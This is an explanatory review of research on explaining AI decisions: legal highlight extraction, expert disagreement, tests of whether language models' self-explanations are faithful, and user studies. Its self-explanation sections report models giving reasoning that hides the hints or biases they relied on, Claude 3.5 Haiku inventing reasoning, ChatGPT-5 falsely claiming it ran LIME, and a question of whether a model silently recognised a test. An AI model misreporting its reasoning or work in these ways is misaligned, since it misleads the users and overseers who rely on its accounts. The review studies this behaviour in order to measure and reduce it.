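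*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* describes these faithfulness scores as strong, which is too generous. ISR's sufficiency is barely above random. It did well on comprehensiveness, but its selection rule is close to that measure. MaRC looks much better, but it searches for highlights that do well on almost exactly these two scores. On ROAR, the test that retrains the model, ISR beat MaRC, and neither came first. MaRC's highlights also failed to preserve every decision, since the F1 score did not stay at 0.77.

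For the expert evaluation, the researchers chose ten cases with a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Expert A read the facts of each case, knowing which right the state had violated but not how the Court had reasoned, and highlighted the passages that supported the outcome. Expert B then saw only the text highlighted by Expert A, MaRC and ISR, 30 sets in all. For each set, Expert B decided whether the highlights together supported a finding of violation, and whether they were enough to conclude that there had been one.

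Most of the machine highlights failed on both counts, while Expert A's were far more sufficient. The main problem was that Expert B could not understand the machine highlights, many of which were fragments such as "stated that, based", or pieces of dates and paragraph numbers. Expert A marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, but still marked less text overall than MaRC did (3,959 tokens, which are words or parts of words, compared with 5,183).

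This is good evidence that nobody should send such highlights to an applicant, but weaker evidence that the classifier had bad reasons. A fragment may come from a legally important paragraph, with the important words cut off by the extraction method. In an earlier phase, the legal experts had judged single highlights with the rest of the case available, and found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. But under their guidelines, they were to take each highlight largely at face value, so broken sentences counted against the methods there too. Extending every highlight to a full sentence before showing it to the experts would help separate the classifier's faults from the extraction method's.

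Expert B could probably also tell which sets came from a person, because Expert A's highlights had normal capitals and punctuation, while the machine highlights were in lower case and had placeholder symbols for characters the model did not recognise. With ten cases and one judge, the exact counts are not very reliable, but the difference in quality is too large to be explained by this alone.

Expert time for the study cost thousands of euros, so the researchers tested whether language models could replace Expert B. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Without examples, Llama 3.1 reached 0.40 on sufficiency and 0.29 on support, Mixtral 0.22 and 0.03, and Gemma 2 −0.03 and −0.23. Giving the models some of Expert B's earlier verdicts as examples helped Gemma but made Llama worse. With only 30 sets, these estimates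 are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for Llama's 0.40 runs from 0.05 to 0.71. All three models are also far behind current ones, so these results are weak evidence of how well a language model could judge today.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The researchers built a new dataset because they had found serious errors in an earlier one, whose training set listed 3,549 cases as "non-violations" when only 652 were. The other 82% were mostly inadmissible applications, which the Court had rejected without examining whether the state had violated anyone's rights. In some others, the Court had found a violation, but its conclusion did not contain the keywords that the dataset's creators had searched for. In a second dataset, from 2021, 726 of the 762 cases listed as non-violations were correct.

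An error of this kind undermines every comparison with expert reasons. A model trained on the earlier data could score well by learning to recognise applications filed after a deadline or without first going through the national courts, and a faithful explanation would identify those facts. A human rights lawyer looking for reasons why the state had respected the applicant's rights would reject that explanation. The lawyer would be wrong to blame the explanation method, because the error was in the expected outcome.

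### How far experts agree on the reasons

Comparison with one expert also assumes that another expert would have marked much the same reasons. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, tested this with two specialists in human rights law. Each read the facts of 40 cases from the same Court, predicted the outcome for every right the applicant had invoked, and highlighted the facts behind the prediction. Across the resulting 76 pairs of highlights, kappa averaged only 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56.

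The average case had 2,764 words, of which one expert marked 485 and the other 373. In a case with exactly those numbers, a kappa of 0.24 means that the experts marked about 150 words in common. If one expert's highlights were scored as an explanation method's output, with the other's as the answer key, the F1 score would be about 0.36.

Xu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to missing information about what the applicant had alleged. Where the Court's database had left out a secondary allegation, the average kappa was 0.09, compared with 0.28 elsewhere. Kappa was also low for the right to a fair trial, which has many parts, and for cases with long statements of fact. Better instructions should therefore reduce the disagreement, but they will not remove it. The Convention is deliberately abstract, and the Court's own judges often split. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024)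 suggests that the judges' different legal traditions may contribute to this, since they come from 46 countries.

Xu and colleagues report that the experts' highlights agreed more when their predictions differed (0.34 against 0.23), and suggest that the experts had picked the same facts and interpreted them differently. This result is unclear, because the paper's description of its coding assigns the higher figure to cases where the predictions were the same, which would be unsurprising.

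They also compared six classifiers with the two experts, using integrated gradients to find the words that influenced each classifier's decisions. The average kappa was between 0.09 and 0.12, which should be judged against the experts' kappa of 0.24 with each other rather than against 1. Giving the classifiers the text of the relevant article made them more accurate but hardly changed their agreement with the experts, so they may have been right for the wrong reasons. Integrated gradients may also have picked out the wrong words.

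Experts disagree in medicine as well as in law. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, had three pathologists mark each of 1,015 tissue images with the features that explain the cancer's grade. Their annotations varied a good deal. Even on the broad patterns that make up the grade, agreement within the groups of three ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 1.00, although the pathologists had seen a suggested grade for every image. Specialists also disagree about the grade itself. In *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, 23 experts failed to reach a two-thirds majority in 36 of 87 cases.

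Agreement is much higher on simpler material. In ERASER's datasets it ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. It can also be high in law when experts rate reasons that someone else has written. In *JPO* (2026), three legal experts scored the reasoning steps of three language models on 800 criminal cases and reached 0.73 on a similar measure. Those models differed greatly in quality, which makes agreement easier. Agreement may also be higher for ratings because a case can have several good reasons, and a lawyer can accept one that she would not have chosen herself. She can rate that reason highly, even though an overlap score would count it as an error.

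Researchers who keep using highlights can at least preserve the disagreement among experts. Mittmann and colleagues trained their model on the share of pathologists who had chosen each feature at each point of the image, rather than on the majority vote. The model located the cancer patterns at least as well as one trained on the patterns directly, scoring 0.713 against 0.691.

### Matching experts or justifying decisions

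The argument against using expert reasons as the standard is that a model may reach a correct decision for different reasons than an expert would. For example, a model might use age to correct a blood pressure reading. An explanation that left out age would agree better with a doctor's reasons but be less faithful to the model.

The opposing argument is that a court cannot tell an applicant she lost because of a paragraph number, even if the classifier did rely on it. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* concludes that the lack of genuine legal grounds makes current systems problematic wherever decisions must be properly justified. A more faithful explanation would make this problem more obvious without solving it.

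The second argument is right about the decision, but it does not make expert agreement a test of the explanation method. When experts reject an explanation, they may be rejecting the model's actual reasons, in which case nobody should rely on its decision without other grounds. Or they may be rejecting only a bad account of those reasons, as may have happened in the ten human rights cases. A justification also does not have to match what a particular expert marked. Because the two human rights specialists agreed so little, it makes more sense to ask whether competent lawyers would accept the reasons.

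Highlights are a poor way to justify a decision because they show which facts mattered but not which rule connects them to the outcome. Xu and colleagues note that two experts can mark the same words for different reasons. The sentence "The court adjourned the hearing six times in nine years" could support a finding that the trial took too long or, if the applicant had requested every adjournment, a finding that it did not.

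Developers can also bring a model closer to human reasons by changing the model itself. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) trained two similar networks on film reviews and taught one to give more weight to sentences that people had highlighted. These weights directly affect the network's decisions, so they are not an explanation added afterwards. The taught network was slightly more accurate, at 90.0% against 88.5%. Human judges then compared the networks' top three sentences for 166 reviews that both had classified correctly. They thought the taught network's sentences supported the decision better in 43% of cases, and the other network's in 20%.

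Training on human highlights may have a disadvantage. When both networks got a review wrong, the one trained on highlights tended to pick sentences that supported its mistake, while the other more often picked sentences that supported the correct answer. Strout and colleagues had too few of these cases to be sure of this. They ask whether an explanation should give the best support for a decision or bring it into question. The second kind would be more useful to someone who wants to contest a refusal.

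## Language models that report their own reasons

A lender that uses a language model to assess applications can ask it why it refused someone. The answer will probably be fluent and plausible, but checking whether it is faithful requires independent evidence of what the decision depended on. Researchers have obtained this evidence by training models to follow known rules, by inferring a model's rule from many of its decisions, and by changing details of a case to see whether the decision changes.

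### Reporting instilled weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. A program gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character picked the option with the higher total

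$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled to make the attributes comparable. If Macbeth's weights were 80 for natural light and −60 for ceiling height, he would tend to choose bright condos with low ceilings. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights.

The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weight of each attribute in those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to state how heavily each attribute counted.

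| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| instilled weights and used weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| reported weights and used weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| the original model's reports and used weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| reported and used weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the models had learned the weights well but not perfectly, so it is fairer to compare their reports with the weights they actually used. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in those weights. The reports' true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, and errors in the estimates lower the correlation.

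The models could not have relied much on common knowledge to guess the weights. Most people like high ceilings, but the weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ones. Common sense could still have helped a little if the models had kept some of their ordinary preferences despite the training, but the third row rules this out as a major factor. The original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, could only guess, and their guesses were almost unrelated to the weights that the trained models used. The trained models also could not work out the weights by looking back at their choices, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation.

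This does not establish that the models introspect, meaning that they consult the process that produces their decisions. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on that, and note that training on the choices may have taught the models to give matching reports as a side effect. For example, a model may have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, like any other fact about him, and used this both to choose for him and to describe him. Its report would then be accurate, but it would not show that the model can report on a decision process about which it has learned no such facts.

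For the last row of the table, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on accurate reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The highest correlation they cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This matters in practice because nobody instils known weights in a real lending model. But guessing is harder to rule out for the new characters, because a model's learned associations with Jean Valjean, for example, could affect both which breakfast cereal it chooses for him and the weights it reports. The models may also have learned to use the scale better, for instance by giving a negative number when less of something is preferable.

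### Inferring the reason from past choices

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, inferred the models' existing preferences from their behaviour. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. In one of three themes, the model chooses between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither drug is better on all four attributes. The model also names the most important attribute.

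For each model and theme, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 answers on 400 problems. The regression gives each attribute $f$ a weight $\beta_f$. If drug A is $d_f$ levels ahead of drug B on that attribute, the attribute contributes $\beta_f d_f$ to the preference for A. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.0 and safety 0.8, and drug A is one level ahead on efficacy and two levels ahead on safety. Efficacy then contributes 1.0 and safety 1.6, so safety is the inferred reason for choosing A, although efficacy has the larger weight.

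On 100 new problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the choices, so the models chose fairly systematically. The attribute they named matched the inferred one in only 61.0% of cases. Asking the same model in a new conversation to score how decisive each attribute was produced a similar match rate, 61.3%. Extended reasoning raised the match rate for three of the four models in every theme. The rate fell for Ministral, whose two settings use differently trained versions of the model.

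The 25% expected from picking one of four attributes at random is too low a baseline for the 61% match, because often only one or two attributes favour the chosen drug. If the researchers drew the levels evenly, a random pick among the favourable attributes would match at least 59% of the time when the regression predicts the choice correctly. The models matched at most 76% of the time in those cases (61.0 divided by 80.4). Their stated reasons therefore contained some information about how they weighed the attributes, but perhaps not much more than which attributes favoured their choice.

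The regression may also be wrong about a particular case, since it assumes that the weights never change. When two attributes contribute almost equally, naming the second is hardly an error. The stated and inferred attributes differed in 42% of cases in the quarter where the top two contributions were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

Freedman and Toni checked some of the disagreements by removing each attribute from the problem. In 314 such cases, removing the attribute inferred by the regression changed the model's choice 59% of the time, and removing the stated one changed it 36% of the time. The regression was the better guide to what mattered, though the stated reason often mattered too. They also replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging. The models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of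 cases, which is reassuring, but a model that merely chose reasons that sound sensible would also pass this check.

### The insertion test

A simpler test, which needs no regression, is to add a detail to the case, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the detail. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why Jordan stayed, a model answers that he wants to be helpful. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model may answer that he wants to take the credit. Since "secretly" is the only difference, it must have caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

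Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions, with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the detail | Does not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Decision stays the same | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Early versions of the test used only the first row, where the model mentions 75% of the details that changed its decision. But a model that mentioned every insertion would score 100%, without telling anyone which details mattered. The correlation between change and mention uses both rows:

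$$\phi=\frac{15\cdot 60-5\cdot 20}{\sqrt{20\cdot 80\cdot 35\cdot 65}}=\frac{800}{1908}\approx 0.42$$

A correlation of 1 means the model mentions a detail exactly when it changes the decision, and 0 means that whether the model mentions a detail is unrelated to whether it changes the decision. A model gets no credit for mentioning every detail or none.

Some of the 20 mentions in the second row may still be truthful. For example, adding a missed payment to an application might raise the probability of refusal from 0.6 to 0.95. The decision would stay the same, but the missed payment would be a real reason for it. An earlier version of the correlation allowed for this by using the size of the change in probability.

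The test can also misjudge whether an explanation mentions the inserted word. Cheah and colleagues search for the word and its variants, which misses paraphrases and can count an explanation that names the word only to deny that it had any effect. The test covers only the added details, so a model could do well on it while misreporting how it used the rest of the case.

### Training on the test

Cheah and colleagues used this test to train two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted either a random word or someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". A model earned a reward when it mentioned an insertion that had changed its decision or left out one that had not. They used equal numbers of both cases, so always mentioning the insertion would be right only half the time.

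For random words, the correlation on new questions rose from around zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If the two kinds of error were equally common, the models were right about what to mention in roughly 77% and 70% of cases. For opinions, Cheah and colleagues report correlations of 0.66 and 0.61, but they print the same figures for a different training method, so one set may be a copying error.

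That other method trained the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They learned to do this for random words, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55. But this evidently did not teach them to disclose the influence when explaining a decision, since they often still wrote that the word had made no difference.

If the rewards taught the models to be honest about reasons in general, and not only what to mention, a model trained on one kind of influence should also disclose others. Llama, trained on random words, reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions, but training on opinions did not help it with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. The models also wrote shorter explanations after training, especially when they treated the insertion as irrelevant. Shorter explanations reduce the risk of mentioning the insertion wrongly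 but may leave out other reasons that a refused applicant needs.

The improvement is also hard to measure because Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions changed the decisions only once, before training, and did not update this as the models changed. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the models' decisions drifting towards the recorded ones. On balance, the experiment is better evidence that rewards can teach a model to mention a particular kind of influence than that they make it generally honest. A better test of honesty would be to train the model afterwards to rely on a new influence, without rewarding explanations, and see whether it mentions that influence.

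In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried to train on a much wider range of influences. Their work, from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, uses one language model to search another's ordinary conversations for odd behaviour and test possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had been causing it.

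Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether edits like this would change their behaviour. The improvement carried over to conversations from a different source and to questions with planted hints, which the training had not included. But the task only requires a yes-or-no answer, and anyone with access to the model could get that answer by making the edit and checking whether the behaviour changes.

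Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words would be more useful, but it worked less well. The model with 397 billion parameters became better at recognising when a hint had determined its answer (from 59% to 68% accuracy), while the one with 8 billion did not improve. On other behaviours, the trained explanations helped weak models predict the behaviour but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

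The researchers also looked for signs that the models were using information about themselves that an outsider would lack. They trained each of two small models on data about its own behaviour and on data about the other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training had apparently taught facts about a model's behaviour that an outsider could learn equally well from the same data.

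### Scores and counterfactuals on request

A user can also ask a language model for a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation of its own decision. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested both on record matching, the task of deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing (for example, whether "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750" are the same camera). They asked ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to score the importance of each field in the records and to propose an edit that would reverse the decision.

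Different prompts often produced different rankings of the fields. Agreement between these rankings was mostly between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is perfect agreement.

Teofili and colleagues then compared the models' answers with explanations from specialised methods, which query the model many times. On a deletion test, where lower scores are better, the models' rankings of whole fields scored between 0.15 and 0.32, while the specialised methods scored below 0.1. The edits the models proposed reversed the decision in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for the specialised methods.

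The comparison favours the specialised methods because, like feature ablation, they work much as the tests do. One method keeps altering a record until the decision flips, so all of its counterfactuals passed, as expected. The language model had to propose edits without trying them. Still, between 19% and 37% of its edits failed, so a lender should run each edit through the model before telling an applicant it would have changed the result.

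Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated the scores, and collected 20 answers from each. ChatGPT-5 usually reported running LIME and quoted its weighting formula, but it had not made the many queries on altered cases that LIME needs. In several answers, it described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders" or as the output of a simple rule. Claude consistently described a rule of thumb that gives positive scores to fields that differ and negative scores to fields that agree, and reported that it had not run LIME. Llama described many incompatible procedures. Claude's account is the most credible of the three, but its consistency doesn't prove it true. Applying the rule to the same records and comparing the scores would test it.

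The self-explanations were still useful as a starting point. When the researchers applied the specialised methods only to the fields that the models had named most often, the results were nearly as good as those of a full search and took a fraction of the computation.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, studied how a model's size affects its counterfactuals. They had ten models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, classify film reviews and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to reverse its own decision, and classified the new version. The correlation between size and the share of successful reversals was 0.87, and each doubling in size was associated with a gain of 12 percentage points.

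Kalyvas and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their decisions. Larger models may instead be better writers. An edit that turns a favourable review into a clearly hostile one will reverse the decision of almost any competent classifier, so a model could succeed without knowing anything particular about itself. Testing each model's edits on the other models would help to distinguish these explanations. If a model's edits reversed the other models' decisions as often as its own, there would be no reason to credit it with self-knowledge.

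In one version of the experiment, the prompt had the models identify the key evidence before editing it. Their edits were smaller and overlapped more with human annotators' highlights, but generally reversed fewer decisions. The prompt therefore made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Much of the concern about self-explanations began with chain-of-thought reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes early experiments on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in which researchers rearranged the answer options so that the order biased the models towards a particular choice. The models often picked that choice and gave detailed reasons that never mentioned the order. Models have also made a mistake in the written steps of a mathematics problem and then reached the right answer without acknowledging a correction.

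Later models, trained specifically to reason at length, also disclosed little. In a 2025 experiment summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), they mentioned a hint in less than 20% of the cases where they had relied on one. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had made up plausible reasoning to support an answer given in the prompt.

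Researchers still use hints, with better controls. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that suggest wrong answers to questions the model otherwise gets right, so a switch to the suggested answer is almost certainly due to the hint. The score is the share of those switches where the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Like the early insertion tests, this score covers only cases where the inserted detail changed the decision, so it would not penalise a model for attributing its answer to a hint that had no effect.

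Hint tests also become less informative as models improve. When a model rarely follows bad hints, researchers have few cases to score, and those cases may be unlike its normal decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic admitted that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

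Developers have turned to tools that read a model's internal activity. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used such tools in its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 to investigate questions like whether the model had recognised a test without saying so. Nobody knows the right answers to these questions, so it is hard to judge how far to trust the tools. Karvonen and colleagues tried three of them on behaviours whose causes they had measured. None helped another model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict the effect of an edit better than it could from the conversation alone.

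Some of the evidence on stated reasoning is positive. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. A hint makes reasoning unnecessary because the model can copy the suggested answer, so hint tests may measure faithfulness where it is least likely.

Mayne and colleagues avoided hints altogether. They took real records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease and income, and paired cases that differed in at most two features. A language model decided the first case and explained its decision. Other models then predicted its decision on the second case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

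$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37% for the 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The conclusion was the same when the predicting models saw the chain of thought instead of the explanation for users. These results do not show whether such explanations also help people.

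In about 5% to 15% of cases, explanations were seriously misleading, which meant that all five predicting models got the second case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would not intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

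Some errors were unavoidable because the models do not always give the same answer twice. Mayne and colleagues repeated the questions and estimated that a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B. The gain from its explanations was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

They also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This seems to conflict with the finding of Karvonen and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. The substitute explainers in Mayne and colleagues' study had no special knowledge of the model they replaced, while the outsiders in Karvonen and colleagues' study had trained on the model's past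 behaviour. A model's own explanation may therefore contain information that others lack but could learn by studying the model. Also, some models wrote the explanation before the answer, so it may have influenced the decision instead of describing it.

### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for language models' self-explanations. They give three reasons. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can alter its decision. When a test removes the evidence, the model may still answer from what it learned in training, or refuse to answer because the text has become unnatural.

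Solving the first problem requires repeating the test. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt, and counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent. If the insertion test is run only once, some of the 20 changed decisions in the earlier example could be due to chance.

A good test should reveal when a model is sensitive to trivial changes. If removing a comma turns a refusal into an approval, an explanation that mentions only the applicant's debts is incomplete. But this sensitivity can also mislead a researcher who deletes a sentence about debts and changes the punctuation in the process, since either change could have altered the decision. Harmless edits of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from editing itself. Mayne and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing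 real cases written in the same format.

The last objection is weaker than it looks. If a model names the debts as its reason but still refuses the applicant after someone removes them, the explanation may well be wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. It could also be right, if another reason was enough for a refusal by itself. This problem affects removal tests of any explanation, but a researcher can ask a language model whether the refusal depended on the debts and then test that claim.

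Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether self-explanations help people make decisions and act on them. They still consider faithfulness necessary, because they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also warn that asking for an explanation can change the decision. A lender should therefore test the model with the same prompt it uses for real applicants, including the request for reasons.

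## Experiments on whether explanations help people

An explanation of a model's recommendation could help a loan officer in three ways. She might learn to predict what the model will do with other applicants. She might get better at accepting its good recommendations and overruling its bad ones. And she might make better lending decisions. She could improve at one of these without improving at the others.

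### Measuring prediction

In forward simulation, participants predict the system's decisions and are scored on the share they get right. In counterfactual simulation, they look for a change to a case that would reverse the decision, which is close to what a rejected applicant has to do. In another form of this task, they see the decision on one case and predict what it would be after the case is altered.

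When participants are asked to predict a model's decisions, an explanation can reveal the decision. If a lender's explanations showed refusals in red and approvals in green, participants could predict every decision without learning anything about the model. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* therefore hid the explanations during the test, so participants could use only what they had learned from earlier ones.

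Asking people whether an explanation satisfied them measures only plausibility, although it is much easier than testing whether the explanation helped them. People are also poor judges of how explanations affect them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors. How useful the doctors said the explanations were had no correlation with whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions.

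### Four levels of correctness

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested directly whether people predict a system better when its explanations are more correct. They generated curves that wander up and down at random, then added a peak or a valley to each at a random place. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The wandering produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation to find the added one. The explanation was a coloured band over part of the curve. It did not reveal the class by itself, because participants still had to see whether it covered a peak or a valley.

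The researchers made explanations less correct by moving the band sideways. At 70% correctness, 70% of the band covered the added peak or valley and the rest covered an irrelevant stretch beside it. Each of the 200 participants saw explanations at only one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback.

| Correctness | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
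|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Guessing would give an average accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but hardly differed between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker than it looks, because accuracy at 70% was already close to guessing. The researchers ruled out a drop of 10 percentage points between 70% and 55%, and concluded that the change made no meaningful difference. But a drop that large would have taken the group to 44%, well below guessing. The estimated drops for the first two steps were 6.6 and 8.1 points, so a steady decline that levels off at about 70% fits the results just as well.

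The step from 100% to 85% was inconclusive. The 95% interval runs from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This step matters most to developers because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much. If the true drop is 6.6 points, an experiment would need about 125 people per group, instead of 51, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The averages also don't show how split the participants were. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, which someone guessing would do about 0.6% of the time. Many of the others stayed near chance. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right.

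Only 14 of the 51 people given fully correct explanations named the right pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used. Twelve of these 14 were among the 23 accurate predictors. The other 11 accurate predictors described a wrong pattern or none, perhaps because they had learned to use the pattern but couldn't put it into words. Either way, a correct explanation was not enough for most people, even though the rule was simple.

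Participants often thought they understood the AI when they could not predict it. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked. That share was 40% in the group whose explanations were 70% correct, and 37% in the group whose explanations were 55% correct, even though the latter group's predictions were barely better than guesses.

The experiment used no trained model or real explanation method. This gave the researchers exact control, but real attributions may fail in other ways, such as by scattering credit over the whole input. An overlap of 85% also doesn't correspond to any particular score on a deletion test, so the table can't be used to find where SHAP or LIME would fall. Every group saw explanations, so the results can't show whether the less correct ones were useless or worse than no explanation.

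The lower accuracy may come more from failing to learn the rule than from failing to apply it. If an added peak is highest in the middle, its top is still under the band at 55% correctness, so someone who already knew the rule might still have done quite well. During practice, only the group with fully correct explanations rose clearly above chance. Telling participants the rule at the start would help separate these two causes.

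### Faithfulness scores and human performance

Earlier researchers took explanations from real methods and checked whether the methods with the best automatic scores helped people most. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, participants studied the decisions of a network that had learned a biased way of telling huskies from wolves. By the last session, people who had studied GradCAM maps correctly predicted 84% of its decisions on new images, while people who had seen no maps predicted 63%. Plain gradient maps helped much less on this task but were among the best on a task about leaves. Across the methods, deletion scores were weakly, and possibly negatively, related to how much the maps helped.

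In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), 166 people estimated how often a network correctly classified various kinds of object. People given GradCAM maps were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME. The three groups reported similar satisfaction and trust. Guided backpropagation did best on four of seven automatic metrics, including deletion, but GradCAM did best on insertion, so whether more faithful maps seemed more useful depended on the test. The study had no group without maps, so even GradCAM may not have improved people's estimates.

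*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) describes a third experiment, in which people judged whether a network had labelled a photograph correctly. The correlations between people's accuracy and the automatic scores of the attribution maps were between −0.12 and 0.22. Baer and colleagues list this among the studies of correctness, but the scores measured how well a map overlapped a box that a person had drawn around the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the correlations only for photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so they don't show whether maps with higher scores help people catch the network's mistakes.

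In a more informative comparison, they showed one group maps from a program that marks the most eye-catching object and ignores the network. On a difficult mix of photographs, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% and 73.9% for groups with real attribution maps and 72.4% for a group with no map. Showing people three similar photographs from the training data helped more, raising accuracy to 76.1%.

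None of these designs could isolate the effect of an explanation's correctness. GradCAM produces broad patches and guided backpropagation produces fine outlines, so people may do better with one only because it is easier to read. The methods' faithfulness scores were often close, so any effect of faithfulness on people would be hard to detect. Participants could also recognise many of the objects without help. Baer and colleagues describe three experiments that did control correctness, but these compared correct explanations only with plainly wrong ones. They also measured how well people performed with the AI, not how well they could predict its behaviour.

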